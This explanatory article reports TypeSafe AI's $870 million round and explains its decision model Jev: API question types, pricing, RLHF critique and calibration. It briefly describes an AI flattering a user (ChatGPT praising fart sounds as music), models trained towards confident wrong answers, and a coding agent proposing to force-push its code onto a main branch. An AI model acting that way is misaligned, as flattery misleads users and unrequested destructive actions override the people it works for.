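# TypeSafe AI's $870 million funding round and its decision model Jev

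## The funding round in brief, and how software used AI before Jev

On October 9, 2026, TypeSafe AI, an AI company founded in 2024, announced that it had raised $870 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, joined by Sequoia Capital, the existing investor DCVC and some unnamed angel investors (people who invest their own money), according to TypeSafe AI's *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026), a humorous blog post that gives both figures in a footnote. The company had launched its first product, a model called Jev, on September 15 (its launch post is dated September 14). A program sends Jev some material and a question with preset answers, and Jev returns probabilities for those answers rather than text.

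TypeSafe calls the round a Series A. Start-ups usually sell shares in stages, starting with a seed round to pay for building a product, followed by a Series A, the first large round of venture capital. The names indicate the order of the rounds but little about their size. In July 2025, Thinking Machines closed a seed round at a $12 billion valuation when it was five months old and had no announced product, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. A valuation is the price of the whole company implied by the price of the shares it sells. A post-money valuation includes the cash raised in the round, while a pre-money valuation leaves it out. AI Directory gives one of each for Cognition, the maker of the coding tool Devin. Cognition raised $400 million at $10.2 billion post-money, or $9.8 billion pre-money. Its next round raised more than $1 billion at $25 billion pre-money, or more than $26 billion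 post-money. TypeSafe's announcement doesn't specify whether its $7.5 billion valuation is pre-money or post-money.

### Three ways to sort a support message

Jev is for small decisions inside software, and a typical one is where to send a customer's message. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer on a site that tests Jev against other models, gives an example. A customer complains that a third payout in one week has bounced with an error code, that two contractors need their money by Friday, and that the status page shows no fault. The message could go to the billing, technical, account or sales team.

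The oldest method is a list of rules hand-written by a programmer. Messages with "payout" or "invoice" in them go to billing, and messages with "error" or "crash" go to technical. Rules need no data, only time and some knowledge of what customers tend to write. They return a team name almost instantly, always one from the list, and anyone can look up why. But this message contains both "payout" and "error", so where it goes depends on which rule the programmer put first. A customer who writes "my money never arrived" matches no rule. Each fix adds another rule, and eventually the rules conflict. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), pitches the product for the places in a program where hand-written logic is too brittle.

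A classifier, a model that puts each input into one of a set of categories, can replace the rules. The traditional kind learns from labelled examples, in this case old messages labelled with the team that should have received them. Raschka (2026), in *Language Models for Text Classification*, describes the usual inexpensive method of about fifteen years ago. Developers listed every distinct word in the training messages, perhaps 50,000 of them, and turned each message into a row of counts, one per word and nearly all zero (a "bag of words"). They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that learns how strongly each word points towards each label.

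With four teams, the program adds up the weights of a new message's words for each team *k*, which gives a total *s*ₖ, and turns the totals into shares that sum to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Suppose "payout" and "contractors" bring billing's total to 3, "error" brings technical's to 2, and the other two teams stay at 0. Billing then gets 68%, technical 25%, and the others about 3% each. Unlike the rules, this method returns percentages that show how close the decision was.

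Such a classifier is also very cheap. Jevals ranks trained classifiers ahead of both Jev and LLMs on speed and cost, and Raschka doubts that Jev would beat a special-purpose classifier on a narrow, well-defined problem. But somebody has to collect and label messages to train the classifier, then collect and label more and retrain it whenever the company adds a team. The bag of words also discards word order, so "The app charged me before I cancelled" and "I cancelled before the app charged me" produce identical rows, although only the second customer has an obvious claim to a refund. Later neural networks take word order into account, but as classifiers of this kind they still learn from labelled examples.

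The newest of the three methods is to ask a large language model (LLM), which writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each depending on those before it. The LLM needs no rules or labelled messages, only a prompt that describes the teams and asks which one fits. On September 21, 2026, Jevals sent the payout complaint to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and asked four questions at once: which team fits, whether the customer needs a reply today, how frustrated the customer is, and whether the message asks for a refund. The reply took 1.38 seconds. It was a bulleted list whose first line had "Team" in bold, then "Billing", then a remark in brackets about what billing handles.

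That is a good answer for a human reader, but a program with a queue called "billing" has to extract that one word from the surrounding text, and the next reply may be laid out differently. Deutscher (2026), in *Jev creator TypeSafe closes $870M round at $7.5B valuation*, says applications normally have to condense an LLM's prose into a standard format before they can use it. KIberblick's *Jev* (2026) lists the usual steps. Developers send the model a description of the format they want, which it may not follow, then parse the reply into fields, check the fields, and write extra code to handle bad replies, such as a refusal or a team that does not exist. Parsing cannot catch a reply that confidently names the wrong team.

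### Why writing takes time and costs more than reading

To produce one token, an LLM runs its full calculation, which gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so a reply of 60 tokens takes 60 rounds, one after another. The hardware can process the prompt's tokens together, though, because they all exist from the start.

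Providers charge by the token, and output tokens cost more than input tokens mostly because each output token needs its own round of computation, while hundreds of input tokens can share one. Almeida puts the price of output at about five times that of input. When OpenAI released a new version of its GPT-4o model in August 2024, it charged four times as much for output, at $10 per million tokens compared with $2.50 for input. At those prices, which are now old, a 200-token prompt costs $0.0005 and a 60-token reply costs $0.0006. The reply costs more even though it is less than a third as long, and almost all of it is extra text around the word "billing".

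Reported response times for LLMs vary widely. Almeida's launch post gives 3 to 329 seconds for a full response from a frontier model, while Jevals measured six LLMs on short decision questions and got medians between 0.53 and 2.21 seconds. The ranges probably differ because they cover different models and different lengths of reply. Many of the strongest models write out long reasoning before they answer, and every token takes time and costs money. Even the shorter times matter to a program. A person in a chat window hardly notices 1.38 seconds, but a thousand such decisions, each waiting for the one before, take 23 minutes.

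### Structured output

Before Jev appeared, developers could already partly solve the parsing problem with structured output, in which the provider forces an LLM's text into a format the developer has specified. The format is usually JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields and their values, and the developer describes the permitted fields and values in a schema. For the support message, the schema could require a single field, "team", with four allowed values.

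OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how the software forces the model's output to match the schema. The software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which pieces of text may follow which. Then, after every token, it works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all the others to zero. For example, the model can produce an opening brace at the start, but not halfway through a field name, where it would break the format. Where the team's name belongs, the model can produce only tokens that begin or continue one of the four names.

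On OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas, an older model, gpt-4-0613, matched the required format less than 40% of the time. A newer model trained to understand schemas better reached 93%, and masking the forbidden tokens raised that to 100%. So KIberblick's description of developers hoping for the right format was already somewhat out of date in September 2026, at least for those who used a service of this kind. Almeida concedes in a comparison table that LLMs can produce type-safe values, which always have the form the program expects.

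The output can still fail to match the schema if the reply reaches its length limit or the model refuses a request that it treats as unsafe. The larger problem is that the values can be wrong. OpenAI warns of this in its current documentation, *Structured Outputs*, and adds that a model may invent values when the input has nothing to do with the schema. For example, if the schema allows only four teams, a soup recipe sent to the support desk is still assigned to one of them.

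*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that nearly all models can produce valid JSON, but the values inside it are correct much less often. The best score for correct values was 83.0% when the source was text, 67.2% for images and 23.7% for audio. These figures come from extracting facts into fields, which is harder than choosing among four teams, so they aren't an error rate for sorting messages, but they do show that perfectly formatted output can often contain wrong values. *LLMStructBench* (2026), which tested extraction from everyday emails, also scored structure and values separately, and found that a change in prompting can move errors from the structure to the values.

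Some evidence suggests that forcing a model's replies into a fixed format itself does harm. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) tested small language models on 1,000 problems in five modes, from free text to a strictly enforced schema, for 15,000 replies in all. The strict schema made more replies valid, but it also shifted errors into answers with the right form and the wrong content. These errors are worse for a program, because it can detect a malformed reply and ask again, but if the reply is a well-formed "technical", it sends the payout complaint to the wrong people. The effect may well be weaker in large models, which the experiment didn't cover.

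Structured output also doesn't solve the speed problem, since the model still writes its JSON token by token. The "team" field holds a name but doesn't show how close the decision was, which even the bag of words could do. A developer can add a confidence field, but the LLM generates that number the same way it generates the rest of its text. Almeida, who uses this as a sales argument, claims that such numbers tend to be too high and inconsistent.

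### Labels in plain words

An LLM that sorts the payout complaint using only a description of each team is doing zero-shot classification, where "zero-shot" means it has no training examples for the task. It learned about payouts and billing from its general training on large amounts of text. A developer can add a fifth team by adding a line to the request, without new labels or retraining.

The drawback is that a zero-shot model has only the descriptions to work from. Jevals' request defines billing as the team for payments and payouts, and technical as the team for bugs and error messages in the product. A message about a bounced payout with an error code fits both. A classifier trained on a few thousand of the company's old messages would have learned which team usually handles these.

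Waehner (2026), in *How System One Models Like Jev Change Enterprise AI Architecture*, believes that most of the AI in ordinary software does this sort of task, and adds that companies run these decisions through chat models built for writing. Calçado (2026), in *Classification Is (Often) All You Need*, gives a more concrete account from one start-up, Outropy, his now-defunct company for helping developers build AI products. Outropy offered features under names such as Recommend, Predict and Transform, but nearly all of them used the same classifier. Recommend picked one option from a set, Predict gave each possible outcome a probability, and Transform chose which known operation to apply. The labels arrived with each request and changed every time, so a traditional trained classifier wouldn't work. Calçado kept quiet about the classifier while raising money, because "nobody writes a $3M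 seed check for a classifier".

Calçado said the hard part was getting fast answers with trustworthy probabilities from an LLM that was slow and sometimes made things up. His team put its pipelines through thousands of rounds of automatic optimization, but they were still slow. A cache of earlier work made them usable, with another classifier deciding when the system could skip the call to the LLM. Calçado published this account on the day Jev launched and welcomed the model as what Outropy had been trying to imitate, although he had read only the announcement and had not yet used Jev.

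## 2024 to September 2026: the founders and their case against chat models for automation

TypeSafe had spent two years on the problem Calçado describes before it released anything. Diogo Almeida, Erik Gafni and Sasha Sheng founded the company in 2024, according to *Jev CEO* (2026), a page from AI Engineer, which organised a developer conference where Almeida spoke. Almeida is chief executive, Gafni chief technology officer and Sheng chief operating officer. Gafni had built commercial AI systems and founded Ravel, which applied AI to DNA sequencing. Sheng had been a research engineer at Meta and its AI research lab, FAIR, where her projects included the News Feed.

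Almeida described his route into AI on the a16z podcast, which Andreessen Horowitz produces. He competed in mathematics contests without enjoying them, and he considers himself a computer scientist first and an AI researcher second. He entered the field by winning a contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts predictive modelling competitions. By his account, he won by automating as much of the work as possible rather than through clever mathematics. He then joined a start-up run by the AI entrepreneur Jeremy Howard and also worked at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research labs. Shao (2026) reports in *Jev, an AI for making quick decisions, has been a viral hit* that he took a year and a half off to travel, meditate and play games before joining OpenAI in 2020.

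AI Council's *Diogo Almeida*, a speaker page from another conference, calls him a co-inventor of ChatGPT, InstructGPT, GPT-4 and the training method behind them. The author lists support a more modest claim. InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Almeida is fourth of the twenty authors on its paper, according to the list reproduced by TalkRL, a podcast on reinforcement learning. AI Engineer's *Diogo Almeida* adds that he co-wrote the GPT-4 technical report and is among the acknowledged contributors to ChatGPT. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the basic version of the training method in 2017, before he worked at OpenAI. Almeida's own launch post claims only that he helped build the methods that became the research behind ChatGPT, which fits the record.

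### Two years in stealth

TypeSafe operated without publicity from mid-2024 until September 2026. Its *Member of Staff* (2026), a job advert from March, describes a small team aiming to build AI that would change society as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. AI Engineer reports that in 2024 Amazon's cloud division, AWS, picked TypeSafe as one of 80 start-ups from more than 4,700 applications for a programme that offered each up to $1 million in computing credits.

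The company came out of stealth with $40 million from a seed round led by DCVC, according to AI Council. Its valuation at that stage was reportedly about $200 million, though this is unconfirmed. If that figure is right, the October valuation was more than 37 times as high.

The founders spoke more openly about their ideas than about their product. Four months before the launch, Almeida spoke for 36 minutes at AI Council about what was wrong with the rest of the field and never named Jev. He made much the same case at the AI Engineer World's Fair, in a talk titled "What's next after RLHF?" He gave no training algorithm or reliability results in either talk. He has since said on the a16z podcast that TypeSafe could have launched earlier.

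A company with $40 million cannot match the large labs in computing power. At the World's Fair, Almeida argued that this matters less than people think. According to AI Engineer's write-up of the talk, he ranked choosing the right task above data, and data above computing power. He was answering *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which argues that general methods that use more computation win in the long run. TypeSafe's plan depended on Almeida's ranking being right, at least for some kinds of work.

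### What training on human preference rewards

Almeida told Shao that the task he had in mind came from a thought experiment. He imagined a future in which AI had transformed the economy, and asked himself whether most requests to models would come from people or from code running by itself. He decided that the vast majority would come from code, but the labs were training their models to please people.

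The method for that is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where reinforcement learning means training by trial and reward. It starts with a model that has already learned to continue text. For InstructGPT, people first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of its answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*. The gap between two scores gives the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

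P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A))

If answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 88%. In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person has to read these answers, so this stage can use far more of them than human raters could score.

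Human evaluators preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Almeida doesn't dispute the result, and he calls RLHF an unexpected detour rather than simply a mistake. He objects that RLHF trains models to score well on how much people would like an answer, whereas a program that acts on the answer needs it to be right.

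For many questions the two go together, but they can diverge when the person ranking the answers can't tell which are right. Almeida's explanation, according to AI Engineer's write-up, is that a reward model can easily detect and penalise an answer that expresses doubt, while a confident mistake is harder to catch. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right, and raters notice only one wrong answer in four. Raters will then accept a confident answer 90% of the time (the 60% when it is right, plus three quarters of the other 40%). Unless they approve of hedged answers more than 90% of the time, training pushes the model towards unjustified confidence.

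His example at the World's Fair was a social-media post by someone who had sent ChatGPT an audio file of fart sound effects and asked for feedback on their music. ChatGPT discussed it as an eerie atmospheric piece.

That is an anecdote, and the rest of the evidence in the talk is not much stronger. Almeida mentioned an older meta-study that compared people's preferences with actual results, but acknowledged that its numbers may have changed. AI Engineer also notes evidence against the simple version of his claim, since the InstructGPT paper reported fewer hallucinations, or made-up statements, than its GPT-3 baseline. GPT-3 produced hallucinations before any preference training. RLHF can reward a persuasive error, but it can't be the only cause of errors, and it seems to have reduced them in InstructGPT.

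Labs have also added other kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from an automatic check, like whether a program passes its tests. Almeida accepts that a model trained only this way would behave differently, but he estimates that nearly all LLM use still involves models trained partly with RLHF. TypeSafe's RLCD instead aims for probabilities that match how often the answers are right.

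### The 5% that nobody has marked

TypeSafe concludes on its website that RLHF leaves models overconfident and unreliable, so people have to stay involved. In the launch post, Almeida argues that a model that does a task correctly 95% of the time still can't automate it if the model gives no sign of when it is wrong.

Suppose the model sorts 1,000 support messages like the payout complaint and sends 50 to the wrong team. If nothing shows which 50, someone has to read all 1,000 to catch every error, and the company saves no labour. If the model flags 100 messages as doubtful, and 40 of the 50 errors are among them, someone can read those 100 and let the rest go through.

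Whether that is worth doing depends on what a mistake costs, which Almeida's version leaves out. Assume that a person charges $1 to check a message and catches every error in the messages they check. The average cost per message is then:

| Arrangement | A mistake costs $2 | A mistake costs $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | $0.10 | $2.00 |
| A person checks everything | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| A person checks the flagged tenth | $0.12 | $0.50 |

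If each mistake costs $40, Almeida is right, because leaving the model unchecked is the most expensive choice and using the flags costs half as much as checking everything. If each mistake costs $2, the company does best to accept the model's errors, with or without flags. So a model that is right 95% of the time and never signals doubt can automate plenty of work where mistakes cost little, such as filing newsletters rather than approving refunds.

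Customer service, Almeida's favourite example, can also be explained this way. He said on the a16z podcast that OpenAI has been trying to automate it since 2020 and still hasn't, despite strong financial reasons to. At the World's Fair he complained that businesses let AI lead customers through help pages but keep people in charge of expensive decisions. A cautious business would do that with any model that makes costly errors, however it was trained. His examples therefore show that reliability is a real obstacle, but not that RLHF is the cause.

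### Ten steps in a row

Automation usually involves more than one decision, and small error rates compound. If a process has ten steps, each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With a hundred steps, all succeed about 0.6% of the time. For a ten-step process to succeed 90% of the time, each step has to be right about 99% of the time.

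The 60% figure depends heavily on errors at the ten steps being independent. The whole process could succeed up to 95% of the time if the same difficult messages cause every error, but only 50% of the time if no two errors fall on the same message.

Almeida himself distrusts this kind of calculation when others apply it to LLMs. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist and critic of LLMs, has argued that they are doomed because the chance of an error grows with every token. In a launch-week interview published by the Chinese outlet Z Finance, Almeida said the argument looks sound in theory but fails in experiments. He attributed this to "mode dropping", a tendency in training to abandon rare outputs and keep the common, safe ones. Older image generators were designed to cover every possibility and produced blurry pictures, while a later type dropped the rare cases and produced sharp pictures.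 In his view, something similar keeps long texts from going wrong but distorts the model's probabilities. If he is right, the effect he blames for making chat models poor at decisions also helps them complete long tasks.

In 2026, LLM agents, which use tools and carry out many steps by themselves, finish long software tasks without supervision. If errors are independent, an agent that completes a hundred-step task half the time leaves an uncorrected error in about 0.7% of its steps. Its first attempts can be wrong more often than that, because it can notice a mistake and try again. Suppose each attempt is right 95% of the time, a check catches nine errors in ten, and the agent gets one retry. Each step then ends correctly 99.3% of the time, and ten steps in a row succeed about 93% of the time, compared with 60% without checks or retries.

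The strong form of Almeida's claim is that models trained for chat can't be left to work alone. This is wrong for tasks where the output can be checked reliably. He more or less concedes this in the launch post, where he lists mathematical proofs and code optimisation as suitable for LLMs because they can test their output and repeat until something works. Programming offers many such checks, and an agent finds out within seconds if its code doesn't run.

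No test fails when a program sends the payout complaint to the technical team, so the company learns of the mistake when the contractors go unpaid. A second model could review the choice, but it has no known correct answer to check against either, and the review adds cost and delay. A reliable sign of doubt is therefore much more useful for judgements like this than for a coding agent, and the success of agents does not refute this part of the argument.

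Almeida also distinguishes writing software from what the software can do. He said on the a16z podcast that agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code produce much the same sort of code that people wrote ten years ago, only faster. However well an agent builds support desk software, that software still needs some way to judge a message. He wants the program itself to make that judgement, in small pieces of routine work that one person could easily explain to another. He calls the amount of work automated so far a "rounding error", which is an opinion rather than a measurement.

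Almeida also objects to refusals. He told Z Finance that a refusal inside software amounts to a type error, a value of the wrong kind. He accepts refusals in products like ChatGPT, but doesn't want one user's unusual input to crash a program because its developer didn't anticipate a refusal. Removing refusals from the model leaves the developer to decide which uses to block.

Almeida expects developers to keep using LLMs, but to surround one expensive piece of LLM reasoning with dozens of cheap decisions that check and direct it. For that to work, the cheap decisions must be dependable. He wants developers to call Jev with as little thought as they give a database query, but admitted in the same interview that it was still far from that.

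## What a program sends to Jev and what it gets back

A call to Jev has much the same form as a database query. A program sends a structured request over the internet and gets back a reply a fraction of a second later, with fields that are known in advance. The service was in early access at launch, according to AI Engineer. The name "System One model" comes from System 1, psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking.

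In *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model*, Copes (2026) calls Jev a smart `if` statement. An ordinary `if` tests a condition the program can compute, such as whether an order is above $100. With Jev, the condition can be a judgement, such as whether a message is about billing.

### The request

A request names the model and contains a state and one or more questions. The state is the material for Jev to judge, as plain text or JSON. Each question has a type and an instruction in ordinary language. Two of the three types also need criteria, which are the possible answers with a short description of each.

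On September 21, Jevals sent Jev the payout complaint that it had also given to Gemini. The state was a single ticket with three fields: the sender (Priya N., on the Pro plan), the subject line and the message. Named fields are useful because an instruction can refer to one of them. In Copes's example, a form for people who want to sponsor his newsletter, one question is only about the `description` field.

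The state needs to include whatever the answer depends on. One of Jevals' questions was whether the customer needs a reply today. The customer's contractors need their money by Friday, but the ticket doesn't show what day it is, so Jev could not determine whether Friday was tomorrow or four days away. Adding today's date might not be enough, because TypeSafe's documentation warns that Jev cannot compare dates, count or do arithmetic, according to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026). It would be safer for the program to calculate the number of days left and include it in the state.

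Jev answered all four questions in one reply:

| Question | Type | Possible answers | Jev's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle the ticket? | choice | billing, technical, account, sales | billing, 0.97 |
| Does the customer need a reply today? | noul | yes, no | 0.89 for yes |
| How frustrated is the customer? | score | calm (0), mildly annoyed (1), frustrated (2), angry (3) | level 2.34 |
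| Is the customer asking for a refund? | noul | yes, no | 0.07 for yes |

### Choice

In a choice question, Jev picks one option from a list of up to 255. The reply contains the winning option and a probability for every option. For the payout complaint, billing got 0.97, which leaves 0.03 for the other three teams together.

A program that reads only the `choice` field can miss a near tie. In another of Jevals' recorded requests, a coding agent fixing a failing login test proposed a command that would force its own version of the code onto the project's main branch. The options were to run the command, ask a person or block it. Jev gave 0.50 to asking and 0.49 to blocking, but the `choice` field contained only "ask".

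The probabilities Jev gives the options always add up to 1, even when no option fits, as with the soup recipe sent to the support desk. Jevals therefore recommends adding an "other" option.

This also limits Almeida's claim in the launch post that Jev can't hallucinate. Jev can't return a team outside the four, but it can still pick the wrong one.

Choice answers come with a separate `confidence` number, and it isn't the same as the winner's probability. *Jev 図解ガイド*, an unofficial illustrated guide in Japanese, reproduces a reply from TypeSafe's quick-start page about a customer who has failed for three days to connect a payment account. Technical gets 0.840, billing 0.159 and sales 0.001, but the confidence is only 0.596. One formula that gives this figure squares and adds the probabilities *p*ₖ, then rescales the total so that an even split among *n* options gives 0 and certainty gives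 1:

(Σₖ *p*ₖ² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*) = (0.731 − 0.333) / 0.667 ≈ 0.596

Other measures of spread give similar values, so one example isn't enough to tell which one TypeSafe uses. Whichever it is, a developer who wants to act on answers that are at least 90% likely should test the probability rather than the confidence.

### Score

A score question places the state on a scale of 2 to 10 ordered levels, which the developer describes in words. Jev gives each level a probability, and the score is the expected level, meaning the average of the level numbers weighted by those probabilities:

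score = Σₖ *k* × *p*ₖ

Jevals' simplest example is a restaurant review that calls the food fine and the service slow but says the view made up for it. On a scale from negative (0) through mixed (1) and positive (2) to glowing (3), Jev gave 0.69 to mixed and 0.31 to positive. The score is 0.69 × 1 + 0.31 × 2 = 1.31, so the review is mixed, leaning towards positive.

The payout complaint scored 2.34 for frustration, with a probability of 0.66 on "frustrated". For the total to reach 2.34, the remaining 0.34 must be almost entirely on "angry" (0.66 × 2 + 0.34 × 3 = 2.34). Jev therefore assigned a probability of about one in three to the customer being angry and almost none to her being calm or mildly annoyed.

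A program can use the scores to put the angriest customers at the top of the queue. But averaging loses information. A score of 1.5 could come from a customer halfway between mildly annoyed and frustrated, or from a sarcastic message that is equally likely to be calm or angry. The second probably needs a human reader, and the program can tell the two apart only by checking the separate probabilities. The average also treats all steps as equal, so going from calm to mildly annoyed counts as much as going from frustrated to angry. If the last step matters more to the business, the program can use the probability of "angry" directly.

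### Noul

A noul question has a yes-or-no answer, and Jev returns one number, the probability that the answer is yes. The word is short for Bernoulli, after the Bernoulli distribution, which describes a single yes-or-no event in mathematics. For the payout complaint, 0.07 on the refund question means a 93% probability that the customer isn't asking for a refund.

The *Introduction* in TypeSafe AI's documentation lists a confidence field for choice and score but not for noul. A noul hardly needs one, because its value already indicates certainty when near 0 or 1 and doubt when near 0.5.

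Jevals also sketches the code that would act on the four answers. The code sends the ticket to the billing queue, sorts tickets by frustration, and moves a ticket to the front if the probability that the customer needs a reply today is above 0.9, a threshold the developer chose. The payout complaint got 0.89, so it isn't moved to the front.

### Why the answers can't simply be multiplied

Jev answers each question using the same state, without access to the other questions or their answers. TypeSafe says this prevents "context rot", the decline in a model's reliability as its prompt fills up. It should also let a developer add a fifth question without affecting the answers to the first four. When an LLM writes four answers in one reply, by contrast, each answer becomes part of the context for the next.

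The drawback is that the answers are not guaranteed to be consistent. If a program asks separately whether the customer wants a refund and whether the customer does not want one, the two probabilities might not add up to 1.

It is also tempting to read "independent" in the statistical sense and multiply. Suppose an ambiguous message gets 0.5 for "the customer wants to cancel" and 0.5 for "the customer wants a refund". Multiplying gives a 25% chance that the customer wants both. That is right only if knowing one answer tells you nothing about the other. If both doubts come from the same unclear sentence, the two could be true together or false together, and the chance of both is 50%. If the sentence asks for one or the other, the chance of both is zero. In general, for two yes-or-no questions with probabilities *a* and *b*:

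max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

Jev's separate answers give the program no way to tell where in that range the truth lies.

A program that needs the joint probability can ask for it with either a noul about both things at once or a choice between "cancel only", "refund only", "both" and "neither". This departs slightly from TypeSafe's advice to ask about one narrow thing at a time and combine the results in code. TypeSafe wants each question to be something a knowledgeable person could judge within seconds, and whether a customer wants both a refund and a cancellation probably still qualifies.

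Adding scores is safer than multiplying probabilities, because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values, even when the scores are closely related. In TypeSafe's example, a program evaluating a start-up pitch would send separate questions about market size, technical feasibility and how the company differs from its rivals, then combine the three scores using weights set in its code. If the investor's priorities change, the developer can edit a weight without changing the questions.

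### Why one pass saves time

An LLM writes its reply token by token, so longer replies take longer. If reading the prompt takes *R* seconds, each new token takes *d* seconds and the reply has *n* tokens, the total is roughly *R* + *n* × *d*. For example, if reading takes 0.2 seconds and each token takes 0.01 seconds, a model that stops after reading takes 0.2 seconds, one that writes a 60-token reply takes 0.8 seconds, and one that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before replying takes over 20 seconds.

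Almeida says that Jev produces all its outputs in a single query using what he calls a parallel sampler, but he doesn't explain how it works. (A sampler is the part of the software that turns a model's probabilities into output.) Hume (2026) gives the most detailed outside account in *Jev’s Architecture Unmasked*. He made 10,000 calls to Jev and looked at how the response time changed with longer inputs and reordered questions.

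Hume believes that Jev starts like an ordinary LLM, by reading the state and building an internal representation of it, a large set of numbers that encodes what the model has inferred from the text. An LLM would use these numbers to predict the next token. Hume thinks Jev instead passes them to a small extra function that converts them directly into a probability for each permitted answer. Ordinary software then puts the probabilities in JSON, so the model doesn't have to generate the brackets or team names.

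The second saving comes from sharing the state among questions. Hume proposes that Jev processes the state once and stores the result, and that each question then runs as a separate branch that can use the stored state but not the other branches. With a 10,000-token incident report and fifty 40-token questions, fifty separate requests would process 502,000 tokens, while one shared request would process 12,000, about 42 times fewer. This would explain why adding a question barely changes the response time, as both TypeSafe and Copes report.

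Comparing Jev with fifty separate LLM requests somewhat favors Jev, though, because a developer can also put all fifty questions into one prompt. The LLM then reads the report only once, but it still has to write fifty answers in sequence. An LLM that answers a single question with a single token avoids nearly all of the writing time, so Jev's design helps most when a program sends many questions about the same material or would otherwise use a model that writes at length.

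### What TypeSafe has disclosed about the model

The launch post lists a new model architecture, the parallel sampler and the training method RLCD, but gives no technical detail on the first two. Hume infers that the architecture is a causal transformer, the standard design for LLMs, in which each position in the text can draw only on earlier positions. Such a model can still read its whole input at once.

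He also suspects that Jev uses a "mixture of experts", a design that saves computation by running only some parts of the network for each token. He calls this the least certain part of his account, and the whole reconstruction speculative. Response times are indirect evidence, because a different design could produce similar ones. The shared state and separate questions are better supported, because TypeSafe's documentation describes the same behaviour from the user's side.

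Five days after the launch, Botmonster Tech noted that TypeSafe had published no model card (which usually describes a model's training, uses and limits), no weights (the values of the model's parameters) and no public benchmark scores. Without the weights, outsiders can't run Jev on their own machines or inspect its parameters, and they can only guess at its size and training data.

### Limits, and how to switch some of them off

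Jevals describes Jev as text-only, with a context window (the most it can take in at once) of about 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 English words. Both were true of the service in September, but neither turned out to be a limit of the model.

In October, TypeSafe AI's *Jev: For the builders AND dreamers* (2026) revealed that the launch version, jev-1.13.0, had always been able to handle images. The company had also set the context limit below what Jev supports because Jev, like other models, becomes less reliable with longer inputs. Developers can now enable images and longer context by adding a "danger zone" flag to a request. An image can go in the state, an instruction or the description of an answer.

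The same post introduced a preview of jev-1.14.0 and a fourth answer type, `box`, which only the new version supports and which returns a rectangle marking something in an image. TypeSafe advises against using any of the danger-zone features in production. Human Coders News' *TypeSafe AI publie Jev 1.14 avec images, type box et contexte long* (2026) listed the release on October 16 and added that the company expects better handling of languages other than English.

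New versions also affect developers who don't use these features. A program can request a fixed version, such as jev-1.13.0, or `jev-latest`, which points to whichever version TypeSafe currently recommends. The company planned to move `jev-latest` to 1.14.0 a week after the announcement. It expects most answers to improve a little, but even a small shift could send the payout complaint to the front of the queue, which it missed by 0.01. Developers who request a fixed version avoid such changes until TypeSafe retires that version, and the company intends to give 60 days' notice before retiring 1.13.0.

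### The price of a request

At launch, TypeSafe charged $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, though replies still include a count of output tokens. Almeida says existing LLMs cost $0.20 to $10 per million input tokens, about 5 to 240 times as much, before any charge for output.

The request about the coding agent's command contained four questions and came to 434 input tokens:

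434 × $0.042 / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.000018

That rounds to $0.00002, and a dollar pays for about 55,000 such requests. A request that fills the standard context window costs about $0.0013.

Outsiders can easily check the price, but not whether it covers TypeSafe's costs, because they don't know how large the model is or how much computation a request takes. Almeida concedes that he can't prove the price isn't subsidised. He expects it to fall, and says that people will only be able to tell in the long run whether it is sustainable.

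## Jev's probabilities: what calibration means and what is known of the training

TypeSafe describes Jev's probabilities as calibrated, meaning that they match how often the answers are right. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, writes the condition for a yes-or-no question like this:

P(*Y* = 1 | *p̂* = *p*) = *p*

Here *p̂* is the probability the model gives, and *Y* is 1 if the true answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Calibration requires that, among all the cases where the model gives probability *p*, a share *p* turn out to be yes.

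Suppose a support desk asks a model whether each of 100 customers needs a reply today, and later finds out which of them did:

| Model's probability of yes | Messages | Customers who needed a reply | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| 0.30 | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 0.70 | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 90% |

This model is perfectly calibrated. Calibration is defined only for groups of answers. Jev gave the payout complaint 0.89 on this question, and if the customer could have waited until tomorrow, that wouldn't prove the 0.89 wrong, because a calibrated model should be wrong about roughly one in nine of the messages it scores at 0.89.

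### A calibrated model can be useless

In the table, 34 of the 100 customers needed a reply that day. A second model that answered 0.34 every time, regardless of the message, would also be perfectly calibrated, because all its answers would fall into one group and 34% of the customers in that group needed a reply.

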